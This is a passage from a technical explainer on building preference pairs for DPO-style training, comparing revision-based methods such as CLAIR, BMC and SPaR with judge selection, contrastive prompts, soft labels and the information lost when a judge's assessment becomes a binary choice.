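The researchers discarded revisions that broke the required format or changed the answer's length too much, which usually meant that GPT-4-turbo had misunderstood the task. About 29,000 pairs remained, compared with 32,000 judge-selected pairs from the same prompts and target model.

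In one of their examples, a "minimal" revision changed more than the error. The prompt contained a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asked how relevant the example "a restaurant in Paris" was to it. Llama's answer gave the number of Paris restaurants as two in one place and three in another. GPT-4-turbo corrected the wrong count and kept the outline of the answer, but it also added a percentage and a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, and removed Llama's closing question. Most of these other changes seem to respond to the request for a more engaging text.

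To measure how alike the responses were, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used two statistics. Jaccard similarity is the share of all the tokens in the two responses that appear in both. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one response into the other. They also built a control dataset in which GPT-4-turbo answered the prompt without seeing Llama's answer:

$$y_r = M(x) \qquad y_c = \text{Stronger}(x).$$

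Like CLAIR, this control puts a stronger model's text on the chosen side, but it doesn't tie that text to the rejected response.

| Pairs | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | 1,108 |
| Two samples from Llama, judged | 39% | 1,258 |
| Two samples from other models, judged | 18% | 1,203 |
| Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's own | 24% | 1,607 |

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe CLAIR's lead as wide, which is true compared with the control, but the edit distance within CLAIR pairs is only 12% smaller than between two samples that Llama wrote independently. A typical CLAIR pair therefore differs by much more than the single changed digit of an ideal pair. The pairs still gave the largest gain on the study's main benchmark when the researchers used a suitable training loss.

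### Revising towards an existing better response

CLAIR's reviser has to work out for itself what a better answer would contain. If a dataset already has a chosen and a rejected response, the reviser can use the chosen one as a guide. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, developed a method of this kind, which they call BMC. Writing $\tilde{y}_c$ for the revision, the step is

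$$\tilde{y}_c = \text{Reviser}(x, y_c, y_r),$$

and the new pair is $(\tilde{y}_c, y_r)$. In the Apollo example, the reviser would see the draft and the second sample, take the right year from the second sample and put it into the draft. The second sample's wording and its sentence about Michael Collins would ideally stay out of the pair.

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the reviser. For question answering and mathematics, the original pairs had the reference answer as the chosen response and the target model's response as the rejected one. GPT-4 had to correct the model's response by changing as few words as possible, or write "None" if it was already good enough. Dropping the pairs marked "None" removed 31% of the question-answering pairs and 43% of the mathematics pairs. For chat, the researchers took pairs from UltraFeedback and asked GPT-4 to improve the rejected response with minimal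 changes. Revising all 61,135 of these pairs would cost an estimated $876, or about 1.4 cents each.

They also changed the loss so that training concentrates on the words that differ. DPO adds up the changes in log-probability of all the tokens in a response, with equal weight. BMC gives a token that appears in both responses a weight of 1, and a token that differs a weight of

$$1 + \min\left(\frac{1}{p}, \, \delta\right),$$

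where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives the token and $\delta$ is a cap, between 2 and 3 in the main experiments. With a cap of 3, the digit that differs in the Apollo pair would have a weight of 2 if the model were certain of it and 4 if the model gave it a probability of one third or less.

Jiang and colleagues also trained with ordinary DPO on the revised pairs, to separate the effect of the new pairs from that of the new loss. Accuracy in question answering rose from 61.3% with the original pairs to 63.4%, and in mathematics from 48.3% to 49.1%. For a chat model based on Llama-3-8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.0% to 20.6%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 14.8% to 14.4%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, fell from 17.6% to 16.8%. The model's AlpacaEval responses had become about a quarter shorter, so the benefit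 was mainly that it won about as often with less text. A chat model based on Mistral-7B improved on all three measures.

Further experiments with the new loss tested which way of revising a response works best. The figures for question answering and mathematics are average accuracy, and those for chat are the Llama-based model's length-corrected win rate.

| Pair | Question answering | Mathematics | Chat |
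|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair, no revision | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Rejected response improved, with the chosen one as a guide | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Rejected response improved, no guide | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Chosen response made worse, with the rejected one as a guide | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Chosen response made worse, no guide | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |

The guide helped most in chat, where there is often no single right answer. Making a good response worse was less useful, and without a guide it brought no benefit outside question answering. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at imitating the subtle errors of real failures because they have learned to write well. Llama3-70B-Instruct, a weaker model, was nearly as good a reviser as GPT-4. With it, the chat result was 21.8 and the other two scores fell by half a point or less. This may be partly because the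 reviser had the guide and didn't have to know the answer.

Meta had people revise responses for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators first chose the better of two responses and rated how strongly they preferred it on a four-level scale. They could then improve the chosen response by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it try again. Some prompts therefore have three responses, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected.

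Meta's procedure revises the better response, whereas BMC revises the worse one. This improves the best available answer, but the edited response may share little with the rejected one. Meta also trained only on pairs from the top two levels of preference and discarded pairs with similar responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that Meta seems to have aimed for larger differences in quality, whereas CLAIR aims for small differences in the text.

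### Pairs from contrasting prompts

A developer can also decide which response will be the chosen one before generating either. In *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), a model answers the same request under two prompts, for example one that asks for a harmless response and one that asks for a harmful response. The response to the first prompt becomes the chosen one, and no judge reads either. As in revision, the label comes from how the researchers made the pair, but neither response is a rewrite of the other, so they needn't share any wording.

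Yang and colleagues kept the two prompts as similar as possible, often changing only a short description in brackets, so that the responses would differ mainly in the intended quality. They wrote 16 pairs of descriptions for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for story outlines. They then trained a reward model on the response pairs and used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B, which had not been instruction-tuned.

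The judge-selected pairs used for comparison came from sampling two responses to the same prompt and having the model that wrote them score both. When LLaMA-7B produced the data, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on pairs from contrasting prompts in 85% of comparisons for harmlessness, 85% for helpfulness and 79% for outlines. When LLaMA-30B produced the data, the figures were 60%, 48% and 36%. Human raters found the two models trained on LLaMA-30B data nearly equal, slightly preferring the one trained on pairs from contrasting prompts.

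The gap at the smaller size came largely from the model's poor judgments. Yang and colleagues kept the responses from contrasting prompts but replaced their labels with the model's own verdicts. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86% to 89% of comparisons on the three main measures. With LLaMA-30B, the figures were 55% for harmlessness, 47% for helpfulness and 36% for outlines. The smaller model could write a better and a worse response on request, but couldn't reliably identify the better one. Current judges are much stronger than LLaMA-30B, so the advantage over selection that Yang and colleagues found in 2023 may no longer hold.

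*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects to labeling responses by their prompts alone. A model may misunderstand the instruction, and sampling is partly random, so the better prompt doesn't always produce the better response. The paper's method still uses contrasting prompts, but the model also scores the responses itself before training.

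## What is lost when a judge's assessment is reduced to a choice

A judge may reason at length about two responses, score each and assign a probability to its verdict before marking one as better. The preference pair keeps only the two texts and which one the judge preferred. Suppose a judge assesses four responses to the Apollo 11 question: the draft with the wrong year, the second sample and two further samples. The table lists six things the judge could report that the pair would leave out.

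| Left out of the pair | What the judge could report |
|---|---|
| Reasons | The draft gives the wrong year for the landing |
| Confidence | The second sample is better than the draft, with 95% probability |
| Size of the gap | The second sample scores 9 out of 10 and the draft scores 3 |
| Place of the fault | The word "1968", and nothing else in the draft |
| Absolute quality | The second sample is good enough to use and the draft is not |
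| Other responses | Both further samples have the right year and score 7 |

### The six losses

Without the reasons, nothing in the pair links the choice to the year, so training also rewards the second sample's length and its mention of Michael Collins. Some researchers try to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), GPT-4o infers which features probably led annotators to each label, using five groups such as style, tone and harmlessness. These inferences can be plausible but wrong. *From Weights to Words* (2026) instead collects reasons right after each choice, by showing annotators written statements of what a preference model would infer from it and having them affirm or edit each one. An AI judge that reasons before its verdict has already written its reasons down, but developers discard them.

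A judge's confidence that one answer is better than another is separate from the size of the gap between them. A judge can be certain that a missing full stop makes an answer slightly worse, and can hesitate between two essays with very different strengths. Confidence and gap size are easy to confuse because the Bradley-Terry model ties them together, so that a 95% chance of being preferred always means a lead of 2.9 in score. A bare verdict leaves out both. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) notes that such labels omit strength of preference and make order effects hard to diagnose.

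It matters where the error is because DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a response. Only one of the draft's 17 words is wrong, but when the draft is the rejected response, training also lowers the probability of the correct sentence about Armstrong and Aldrin. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a particular weakness in long chains of reasoning, where a single mistake counts against every correct step.

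A verdict that one response is better doesn't show whether both are good or both are bad. Bai and colleagues trained on comparisons but also measured harm on an absolute scale. Crowdworkers had tried to get a model to produce something harmful and rated their success from 0 to 4. A model fine-tuned on those ratings then scored the assistants at different points in training. Some training losses do use a separate label of good or bad for each response.

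Finally, the pair leaves out the judge's comparisons involving the other responses. A judge that picks the best and worst of four responses settles five of the six possible comparisons, all but the one between the middle two. The usual pair trains the target model on only one of those five.

### How many bits a verdict carries

Information theory gives a rough measure of these losses. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A verdict between two responses therefore carries at most 1 bit, and it carries less if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose either response is equally likely to be better beforehand, and the judge is right with probability $q$ whichever it is. The verdict then carries

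$$I = 1 + q \log_2 q + (1 - q) \log_2 (1 - q)$$

bits about the true order. At $q = 0.9$ this is 0.53 bits, and at $q = 0.75$ it is only 0.19. A judge that is right three times in four has thus lost four fifths of the bit, although its accuracy is halfway between chance and perfection.

Reporting confidence can recover some of the lost information. A judge that is right 75% of the time might be right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, with the two kinds equally common. If it also reports whether each pair is easy or hard, its choice carries 0.71 bits on easy pairs and 0.01 on hard ones. The average is 0.36 bits, nearly twice the 0.19 bits from the choice alone, even though the judge is no more accurate.

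The more responses the judge compares, the more information is lost by recording only the best and the worst. Naming the best and worst of four responses has 12 possible outcomes, which is 3.6 bits. A full ranking has 24, or 4.6 bits, so naming only the best and worst loses exactly one bit. With 16 responses, the best and worst give 7.9 bits and the full ranking gives 44.3. These are upper limits for a judge that makes no mistakes. Pointing to the one wrong word in the 17-word draft would give 4.1 bits if each word were equally likely to be the wrong one.

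Bits measure how many possibilities a report rules out, not how much a model learns from it. Most of what the target model can learn is in the two texts, and the label only determines which one training moves the model toward.

### Preference information inside the judge

A verdict may fail to convey even the preference itself. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested this in *Opening LLM Judges* with LLMBar, a benchmark with an adversarial part in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. They gave each pair to 50 open-weight judges in both orders and averaged the results. On the adversarial part, the judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, worse than chance, although the median judge reached 89% on the easy part.

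The researchers then read the judges' activations, the internal numbers a model computes while producing its output, without changing the judges themselves. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the human labels from these numbers. The probes' predictions matched the labels 84.6% of the time. By the formula above, a verdict with 45.6% accuracy carries less than 0.01 bits, and a prediction with 84.6% accuracy carries 0.38 bits.

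Part of that result comes from a shortcut. Choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this benchmark, and a probe can learn to do that. Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before training the probe. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. The 68.6% figure is the better estimate of how much information about quality the activations contain, and it still amounts to 0.10 bits. The researchers claim only that a probe can recover this information, and the result doesn't show that a judge used it to reach its verdict.

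To test whether the recovered preferences make better training data, they labeled the same pairs with the judge's verdicts, a probe's predictions and the original human labels. They then trained small models with DPO on each version and tested them on other human-labeled pairs from the same benchmark. On adversarial LLMBar, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 46.3% when trained on verdicts, 78.7% on probe labels and 82.5% on human labels. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 62.5%, 77.5% and 86.3%. On RewardBench 2, where verdict labels already gave more than 90%, probe labels added 1 to 3 points, and a second run of one of these settings showed no gain.

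The LLMBar result is less impressive than it looks. The test for the smaller model had only 80 pairs. Shorter answers usually win on that benchmark, so the trained models may have partly learned to prefer them. The test also measures how well a model ranks existing answers, not how well it writes.

The method needs human labels for each kind of data, which AI feedback was supposed to make unnecessary. A probe trained on LLMBar and applied unchanged to RewardBench 2 fell short by 29 points. Where labels were available, a simpler probe scored 30 points higher than verdicts averaged over both orders on LLMBar and 16 points higher on RewardBench 2, but gained 5 or less on the other six benchmarks. It did slightly worse than the verdicts on JudgeBench and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The gain was largest where length alone predicted the human label well.

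The probe also gave no gain on two benchmarks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Many developers already make preference pairs from single scores, so they may gain little from a probe. Those who use pairwise verdicts can't get the probe's benefit by asking the judge more often. In a comparison with 256 human labels per setting, taking the majority of five verdicts raised average accuracy only from 56.8% to 58.1%, while the probe reached 68.2%.

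### Soft labels and margins

A soft label keeps the judge's confidence. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three ways to get one from a language model: asking for a verdict several times and averaging the answers, asking for a numerical preference score, or reading the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible verdicts.

Bai and colleagues found that training on these probabilities led to much better results than training on hard labels. The method worked poorly when the feedback model reasoned before answering, because its written reasoning usually stated which option was better and the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. Without a limit on the probabilities, the assistant learned to write more extreme responses. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more. But the tighter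 limit gives nearly every pair a weak preference, so it doesn't recover how confident the judge was in each choice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a score lead of only 0.41.

DPO needs a modified loss to use soft labels. Let $p$ be the probability that the chosen response is better, and let $h$ be its implicit reward minus that of the rejected response. Conservative DPO mixes the ordinary loss with the loss for the opposite verdict:

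$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(h) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-h).$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(h) = p$. With $p$ at 0.75, training aims for a difference of 1.10 and pushes back if the difference grows larger, whereas with a hard label a larger difference always lowers the loss. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes another loss, which scales the difference by the confidence:

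$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big((2p - 1)\, h\big).$$

With the same $\beta$, conservative DPO and the geometric loss treat a pair identically at the first training step. Both give it a weight of $p - 0.5$, which is 0.45 for a 95% preference and 0.05 for a 55% preference. Later, conservative DPO stops at its target, while the geometric loss keeps widening the difference, but more gently for uncertain pairs.

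The researchers compared the losses on a small PaLM 2 model, using labels from a larger PaLM 2 model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against GPT-4.

| Labels and loss | Everyday planning | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, ordinary DPO | 66.2 | 16.2 | 41.0 | 4.0 |
| Soft labels, conservative DPO | 35.7 | 16.1 | 39.5 | 3.8 |
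| Soft labels, geometric loss | 72.4 | 19.8 | 43.3 | 4.7 |

The same soft labels made the model worse with one loss and better with the other. Conservative DPO was the best of the three at predicting the judge's preferences but the worst at producing preferred text. The researchers' explanation is that it reproduces the preference probabilities accurately, but when a model always writes its most probable words, its output depends on where its distribution peaks. The judge that supplied the labels also picked the winners, so the gains may partly reflect its preferences.

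Soft labels also add little when the judge is nearly always sure. In the popular datasets that *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* examined, the labels were concentrated between 95% and 100%, and the researchers had to build new pairs whose responses were closer in quality to get a wider spread. On adversarial LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the judges tended to be more confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones, so soft labels would give the mistakes more weight.

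Developers can preserve the size of the gap by turning the judge's scores into a margin or a weight. A margin $m$ replaces $h$ with $h - m$ in the DPO loss, so the chosen response has to lead by more before the loss becomes small. This preserves the gap only if $m$ varies from pair to pair. SimPO, a popular variant of DPO covered in a survey by Xiao, Wang and colleagues, uses the same margin for every pair. OPTune, another method in the survey, multiplies the loss for each pair by $\sigma$ applied to a multiple of the gap in reward. This weight is 0.5 when the two responses have equal rewards and approaches 1 as the gap grows, so a pair with a very large gap gets at most twice the weight of a pair with no gap.

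### Ranked lists and credit for parts of a response

Training on a ranked list uses the responses that a single preference pair leaves out. One such method, RRHF, computes each response's average log-probability per token and adds a penalty whenever a lower-ranked response has a higher average than one ranked above it. It also trains the model to imitate the top response. With four responses, RRHF uses all six comparisons, but it ignores how far apart the judge's scores are. The extra comparisons may help only a little, since forming more pairs from the same responses barely changed Tülu 3's performance.

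Other methods address where the error is. Step-DPO finds the first wrong step in a multi-step solution and pairs it with a correct step that continues from the same beginning, so training leaves alone the correct steps before the error. TI-DPO estimates how important each token is from the model's gradients and from an assumption about how importance varies with position. These estimates give training more detail, but they don't come from the judge, so even if the judge identified "1968" as the error, TI-DPO has to locate it again indirectly.

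A judge or annotator can instead score every step. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from feedback in words, reports that scoring each step substantially outperforms giving a single score for the outcome. It also notes that step-by-step scores are expensive, and hard to define for tasks where it is unclear whether an intermediate step is right.

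### Training on written feedback

The most direct way to keep the judge's reasons is to train on the text of the critique. Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how much they compress feedback. Preference pairs are at one end because they reduce a whole comparison to a single number. At the other end, each training example consists of a prompt, a critique of a first response and the revised response. In the Apollo case, the critique would include the year of the landing, 1969.

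Early work in this area dropped the critique and trained the model only to produce the revision, much as the first stage of Constitutional AI did. A later method, ALT, keeps the critique in the model's input during training, so the model learns how criticisms lead to corrections. But the model may also learn to follow any criticism, including false ones. If a critique wrongly claimed that the landing was in 1970, the model might replace the correct year with that one.

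Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that no theory yet explains when written feedback reduces the amount of data a model needs. They also consider it increasingly worthwhile to compress an assessment into a preference pair, because AI judges can produce such labels in very large numbers. A detailed critique isn't automatically a better use of the same budget than many short verdicts.

### What revision keeps

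Revision seems to avoid these losses, since the reviser has to find the fault and repair it. In the Apollo example, the pair does preserve the fault's location. The draft and the revision are identical up to the year, so the model gives the words before it the same probability in both, and those probabilities cancel in the difference that DPO computes.

The less a reviser changes, the more clearly the pair shows where the error was. In a typical CLAIR pair, the corrected error is one of many changes, and nothing marks it as the important one.

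Pairs made by revision also leave out the reasons, since they don't include the critique. Bai and colleagues tested whether the critique was needed. They had models of several sizes revise harmful responses with and without writing a critique first, then scored the results with a preference model trained on human judgments of harmlessness. Smaller models did better with critiques. For large models there was no noticeable difference, although the researchers also describe the critiqued revisions as always slightly better. When they read samples from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, they found that the critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses.

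Large models could evidently remove harmful content without first writing down what was wrong with it. That result concerns the quality of the revision, and the target model might still learn more if it saw the critique during training. A critique may also contribute more when the fault is a wrong date or a flawed proof, because in harm removal the instruction already specifies the fault. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques in their main experiments because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it notice subtler harms.

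Leaving out the reason for a choice can also hide a trade-off. In the same experiments, harmlessness scores rose with each of the four successive revisions, while scores that measured only helpfulness fell. A pair made from the original and the last revision would mark the revision as better without recording that it was more harmless but less helpful.

Revision does not recover the remaining items in the table. The label is hard whether the reviser corrected a serious error or only replaced a comma. A rewrite of a very poor response can still be poor. Revision usually produces no ranking of alternatives, and when the reviser makes several revisions, pairing the first version with the last omits those in between. Developers can recover the confidence and the gap by having a judge compare or score the original and the revision, but they pay for both procedures and depend on the judge again.

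## Whether smaller differences between the two responses teach more

The case for revision rests on minimal contrast, the closeness between responses that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed CLAIR to produce. Their reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. A pair teaches through the differences between its two responses.
2. Two independent samples differ in many ways that have nothing to do with which is better.
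3. A model trained on the pair learns those irrelevant differences too.
4. A reviser that copies most of the original removes many of them.
5. Revision therefore gives a cleaner signal than selection.

The first step follows from the loss functions, which depend only on how the two responses compare. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the second step in *SPAR* with a model that has to write a story ending in a particular sentence. The model may retell *Little Red Riding Hood* in one sample and *Hansel and Gretel* in another. If only *Hansel and Gretel* ends as requested, the pair marks that whole story as better than the other.

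Steps three and four are claims about what models and revisers do, so they need evidence. The conclusion also depends on the unlisted assumption that the differences a reviser removes would have done harm and that those it keeps include the important fault.

### The Apollo pair word by word

A model's log-probability for a response is the sum of its log-probabilities for each word, given the words before it. (Models actually work with tokens, which are often parts of words, but the reasoning is the same.) For the word $w_t$, let

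$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})$$

be the change in its log-probability since training began. The difference between the two implicit rewards in the DPO loss is then

$$h = \beta \Big( \sum_t \delta_t(y_c) - \sum_t \delta_t(y_r) \Big).$$

The table applies this to the Apollo 11 draft and its revision, using invented numbers for one point in training. The model's probability of continuing the shared opening with "1969" has risen from 40% to 75%, and its probability of continuing with "1968" has fallen from 50% to 20%.

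| Part of the response | Change in the revision | Change in the draft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in" | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| "1969" or "1968" | 0.63 | −0.92 | 1.55 |
| "Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on its surface" | −0.20 | −0.26 | 0.06 |
| Whole response | 0.13 | −1.48 | 1.61 |

The contributions of the seven shared opening words to $h$ cancel exactly at every step of training, even though the model here has become less likely to write them. The nine words after the year are also identical, but their contributions cancel only approximately, because the model's predictions for them can depend on whether the response said "1969" or "1968". With $\beta$ at 0.1, $h$ is 0.16 and the loss is 0.62. The year accounts for 96% of $h$.

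The effect on the year is also very specific. To predict the next word, a model gives every candidate a raw score $z$, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. The total is the same for both years because both follow the same opening, so it drops out of the difference:

$$\log \pi_\theta(1969) - \log \pi_\theta(1968) = z_{1969} - z_{1968}.$$

This part of the gradient raises one raw score, lowers the other by the same amount and does not directly change the remaining candidates' scores. Those scores may still shift because all predictions share the model's parameters.

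The draft and the second sample, by contrast, differ from the first word, so no words cancel exactly, and all 17 words of the draft and all 31 of the second sample affect $h$. Training on this pair can lower the loss by making the model more likely to mention Michael Collins, without correcting the year. Training also makes "1968" less likely after the draft's opening, but the pair doesn't supply the right year at that point. The other candidates' raw scores rise in proportion to the probability each already has, so if the model's second guess were 1970, then 1970 would gain the most.

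Concentrating the signal on one word can require a very large change in that word's odds. Lowering the loss for the revised pair to 0.31 requires an $h$ of 1. If all of that had to come from the year, the odds of "1969" over "1968" would have to grow by a factor of about 22,000. In the longer pair, the change can be spread across dozens of words.

The position of the edit also matters. If the reviser had moved the date to the front of the sentence, no words would have cancelled exactly, even though the revision would still have corrected only one fact.

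### SPaR

Cheng and colleagues tested the argument on instruction following, where one detail can make a response fail. They began with two artificial tasks in which the same correction came either alone or with an irrelevant change.

In the first task, the model had to write a letter a given number of times, such as twelve a's, in either upper or lower case. The rejected response was in lower case and had the wrong number of letters. The chosen response had the right number, in lower case for one set of pairs and in capitals for the other. The model trained on the set with capitals quickly learned to write capitals, but its counting improved less than the other model's.

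In the second task, the model had to begin a story with one given sentence and end it with another. The rejected response lacked one of these sentences. The chosen response had both, and told either the same story as the rejected response or a different one. Training on pairs with the same story made the model more accurate, while training on pairs with different stories made it less accurate.

These are the most direct tests of the argument, because the chosen response was correct in both versions of each task and only the irrelevant change varied.

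The full method, SPaR, uses one base model in two roles. The actor answers prompts, and the refiner judges and rewrites the answers. GPT-4o-mini supplied the data to prepare both: about 8,000 responses for the actor, and about 9,000 judgments and 3,000 minimal corrections for the refiner. Three rounds of training follow, each with 10,000 new prompts:

1. The actor writes several responses to each prompt. The refiner judges each response five times, and the majority verdict decides whether it follows the instruction.
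2. The refiner writes several revisions of a failed response and judges them. If none passes, it revises the revisions, and so on through a branching tree until one passes or the search reaches its limit.
3. The failed response and the successful revision form a preference pair. DPO trains the actor on about 5,000 such pairs, with a small extra term that rewards imitating the chosen response.
4. The refiner learns from its successful revisions and from the judgments that agreed with the majority.

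The search helps because a single attempt at revision often fails. In a test on 200 failed responses, GPT-4o judged that 69.5% of the revisions made in one attempt followed the instruction, compared with 79.0% of those found by tree search. Other methods that used the same amount of computation reached 71.0% and 74.0%. The refiner accepted 90.5% of the tree-search revisions, so it was too lenient with its own work.

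Cheng and colleagues compared SPaR with three other self-improvement methods. Self-Rewarding is the self-judging method introduced earlier, and Meta-Rewarding adds a step in which the model judges its own judgments. SELF trains on refined responses without using the originals as rejected responses. The table gives average scores on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, and on FollowBench, which includes more subjective instructions.

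| Method | Llama-3-8B, IFEval | Llama-3-8B, FollowBench | Mistral-7B, IFEval | Mistral-7B, FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.9 | 63.5 | 57.5 | 60.4 |
| Self-Rewarding | 79.3 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 79.9 | 67.3 | 68.0 | 64.1 |
| SELF | 80.4 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 62.3 |
| SPaR | 81.8 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 64.7 |

SPaR did best throughout, but the comparison with the two self-judging methods wasn't quite even. All three methods started from GPT-4o-mini's responses and judgments, but SPaR also had GPT-4o-mini's corrections. Llama-3-70B-Instruct improved with SPaR from 83.4 to 86.1 on IFEval without any of this data, so SPaR doesn't always need a stronger model's data. The researchers report no self-judging results at that size.

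Without refinement, the Llama-3-8B model trained with SPaR fully followed 75.4% of IFEval prompts, down from 78.0%, and its FollowBench score fell from 68.8 to 65.7. Removing the tree search or the repeated rounds lowered the scores less. The average text similarity was 0.90 for SPaR's refined pairs and 0.85 for pairs of independent samples, a modest difference, as it was for CLAIR.

Closer pairs may not be the only reason that refinement helped. Refinement also provides correct examples for prompts on which all of the actor's samples fail, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

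### Random differences and systematic ones

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) examined whether models learn whatever differences their training pairs contain. They used DPO to train LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on pairs of its own responses, with a reward model choosing the better response in each pair. GPT-4o-mini then named the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 training pairs. Only 42% of these differences were improvements in a relevant quality such as helpfulness or truthfulness. The others concerned irrelevant features such as tone, or favoured the rejected response.

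GPT-4o-mini also compared the model's responses to new prompts before and after training. It found a mix of differences similar to that in the training pairs, and only 30% of the differences were relevant improvements. This supports the third step of the argument, although some of the similarity may arise because GPT-4o-mini tends to name the same features whatever it compares.

An irrelevant difference matters more when it appears more consistently on the same side. Suppose that in each of $n$ pairs, one response has a bullet list and the other doesn't, and that the chosen response has the list in a share $s$ of the pairs. Before the first DPO step, every pair has the same weight, so the net push towards bullet lists is proportional to $2s - 1$. If lists are unrelated to the label, $s$ is close to one half, and chance typically moves $2s - 1$ away from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is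 0.10 with 100 pairs and 0.006 with 30,000. If a reviser adds a list to every response, $2s - 1$ is 1 however many pairs there are.

In a large dataset, random differences between independent samples may do little harm, but a reviser's habits recur in every pair, and the model can learn them as a style. For example, CLAIR's reviser added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital to one answer. A single remark like that has little effect, but if the reviser regularly added colourful remarks, the model would learn to do so too. Selection can have the same problem if the judge consistently favours something irrelevant, such as length.

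The two artificial tasks only partly fit this distinction. The capitals were a systematic difference, since every correct response in that set had them. The change of story seems closer to a random difference, yet it still made the model worse, possibly because a different story adds many irrelevant words to $h$, which can outweigh the effect of one missing sentence.

Huang and Goyal also compared two datasets that differed only in their labels. Each pair had one response from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one dataset, a reward model chose the better response, which was Gemma's about 70% of the time. In the other, Gemma's response was always the chosen one. Training on the reward model's labels raised LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.2% to 20.0%, while training on the fixed labels lowered it to 10.3%. Gemma's responses differed from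 Mistral's in style, including by having more emojis, and the model trained on the fixed labels picked up Gemma's style. But the fixed labels contradicted the reward model in about 30% of pairs, so wrong labels may explain part of the fall.

Systematic differences can do more damage in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on pairs for 10,000 safety-related prompts. They then gave the models harmful requests and counted how often GPT-4o gave the response its highest harmfulness rating. In one dataset, GPT-4o had written every chosen response and the model being trained had written every rejected one. After training on it, Llama-3.1-8B gave such harmful responses to 56% of the requests. The rate was 16% when both responses came from Llama and a reward model picked the better one. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the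 rates were 52% and 3%.

A simple linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's responses from the target model's almost perfectly, and on these pairs the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial signs of each response's source rather than what made a response safe, but the researchers couldn't identify those signs. In a similar dataset, the rate of harmful responses was 51%. It was 49% when they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% when they removed formatting marks, and 53% when they matched the responses' relevance to the prompt.

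The safest models were trained on pairs whose two responses the classifier could tell apart moderately well. When it could hardly tell them apart, the pairs may have contained too little information about safety. The source of the responses made almost no difference to scores on general benchmarks.

GPT-4o wrote its responses in these experiments from scratch, so light revisions should do less harm. However, everything a separate reviser adds still appears in the chosen response.

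### Close pairs without a reviser

Developers can also look for close pairs among the samples they already have. Huang and Goyal proposed a score for this purpose, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\text{reward gap}) - 0.5}{\text{edit distance} + \text{log-probability gap} + 1}.$$

The score's numerator grows with the difference in quality, as measured by a reward model. The denominator grows with the number of tokens that differ and with the gap between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses. A high score means that much of the difference between the responses is a difference in quality. Across the models that Huang and Goyal trained, a dataset's average score correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in win rate. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward gap alone and −0.51 for edit distance alone.

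They then chose the pair with the highest DCRM from each prompt's existing samples, instead of the pair with the largest reward gap. For LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on its own samples, the average edit distance fell from 434 tokens to 356 and the win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the win rate stayed at 22.4%, perhaps because that model's samples were already very similar.

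Choosing pairs for closeness alone, with the reward gap removed from the formula, raised LLaMA-2's win rate only from 12.6% before training to 14.8%. The closest pairs lacked many useful differences as well as irrelevant ones. Training on very similar pairs can also make the model less likely to produce the chosen response.

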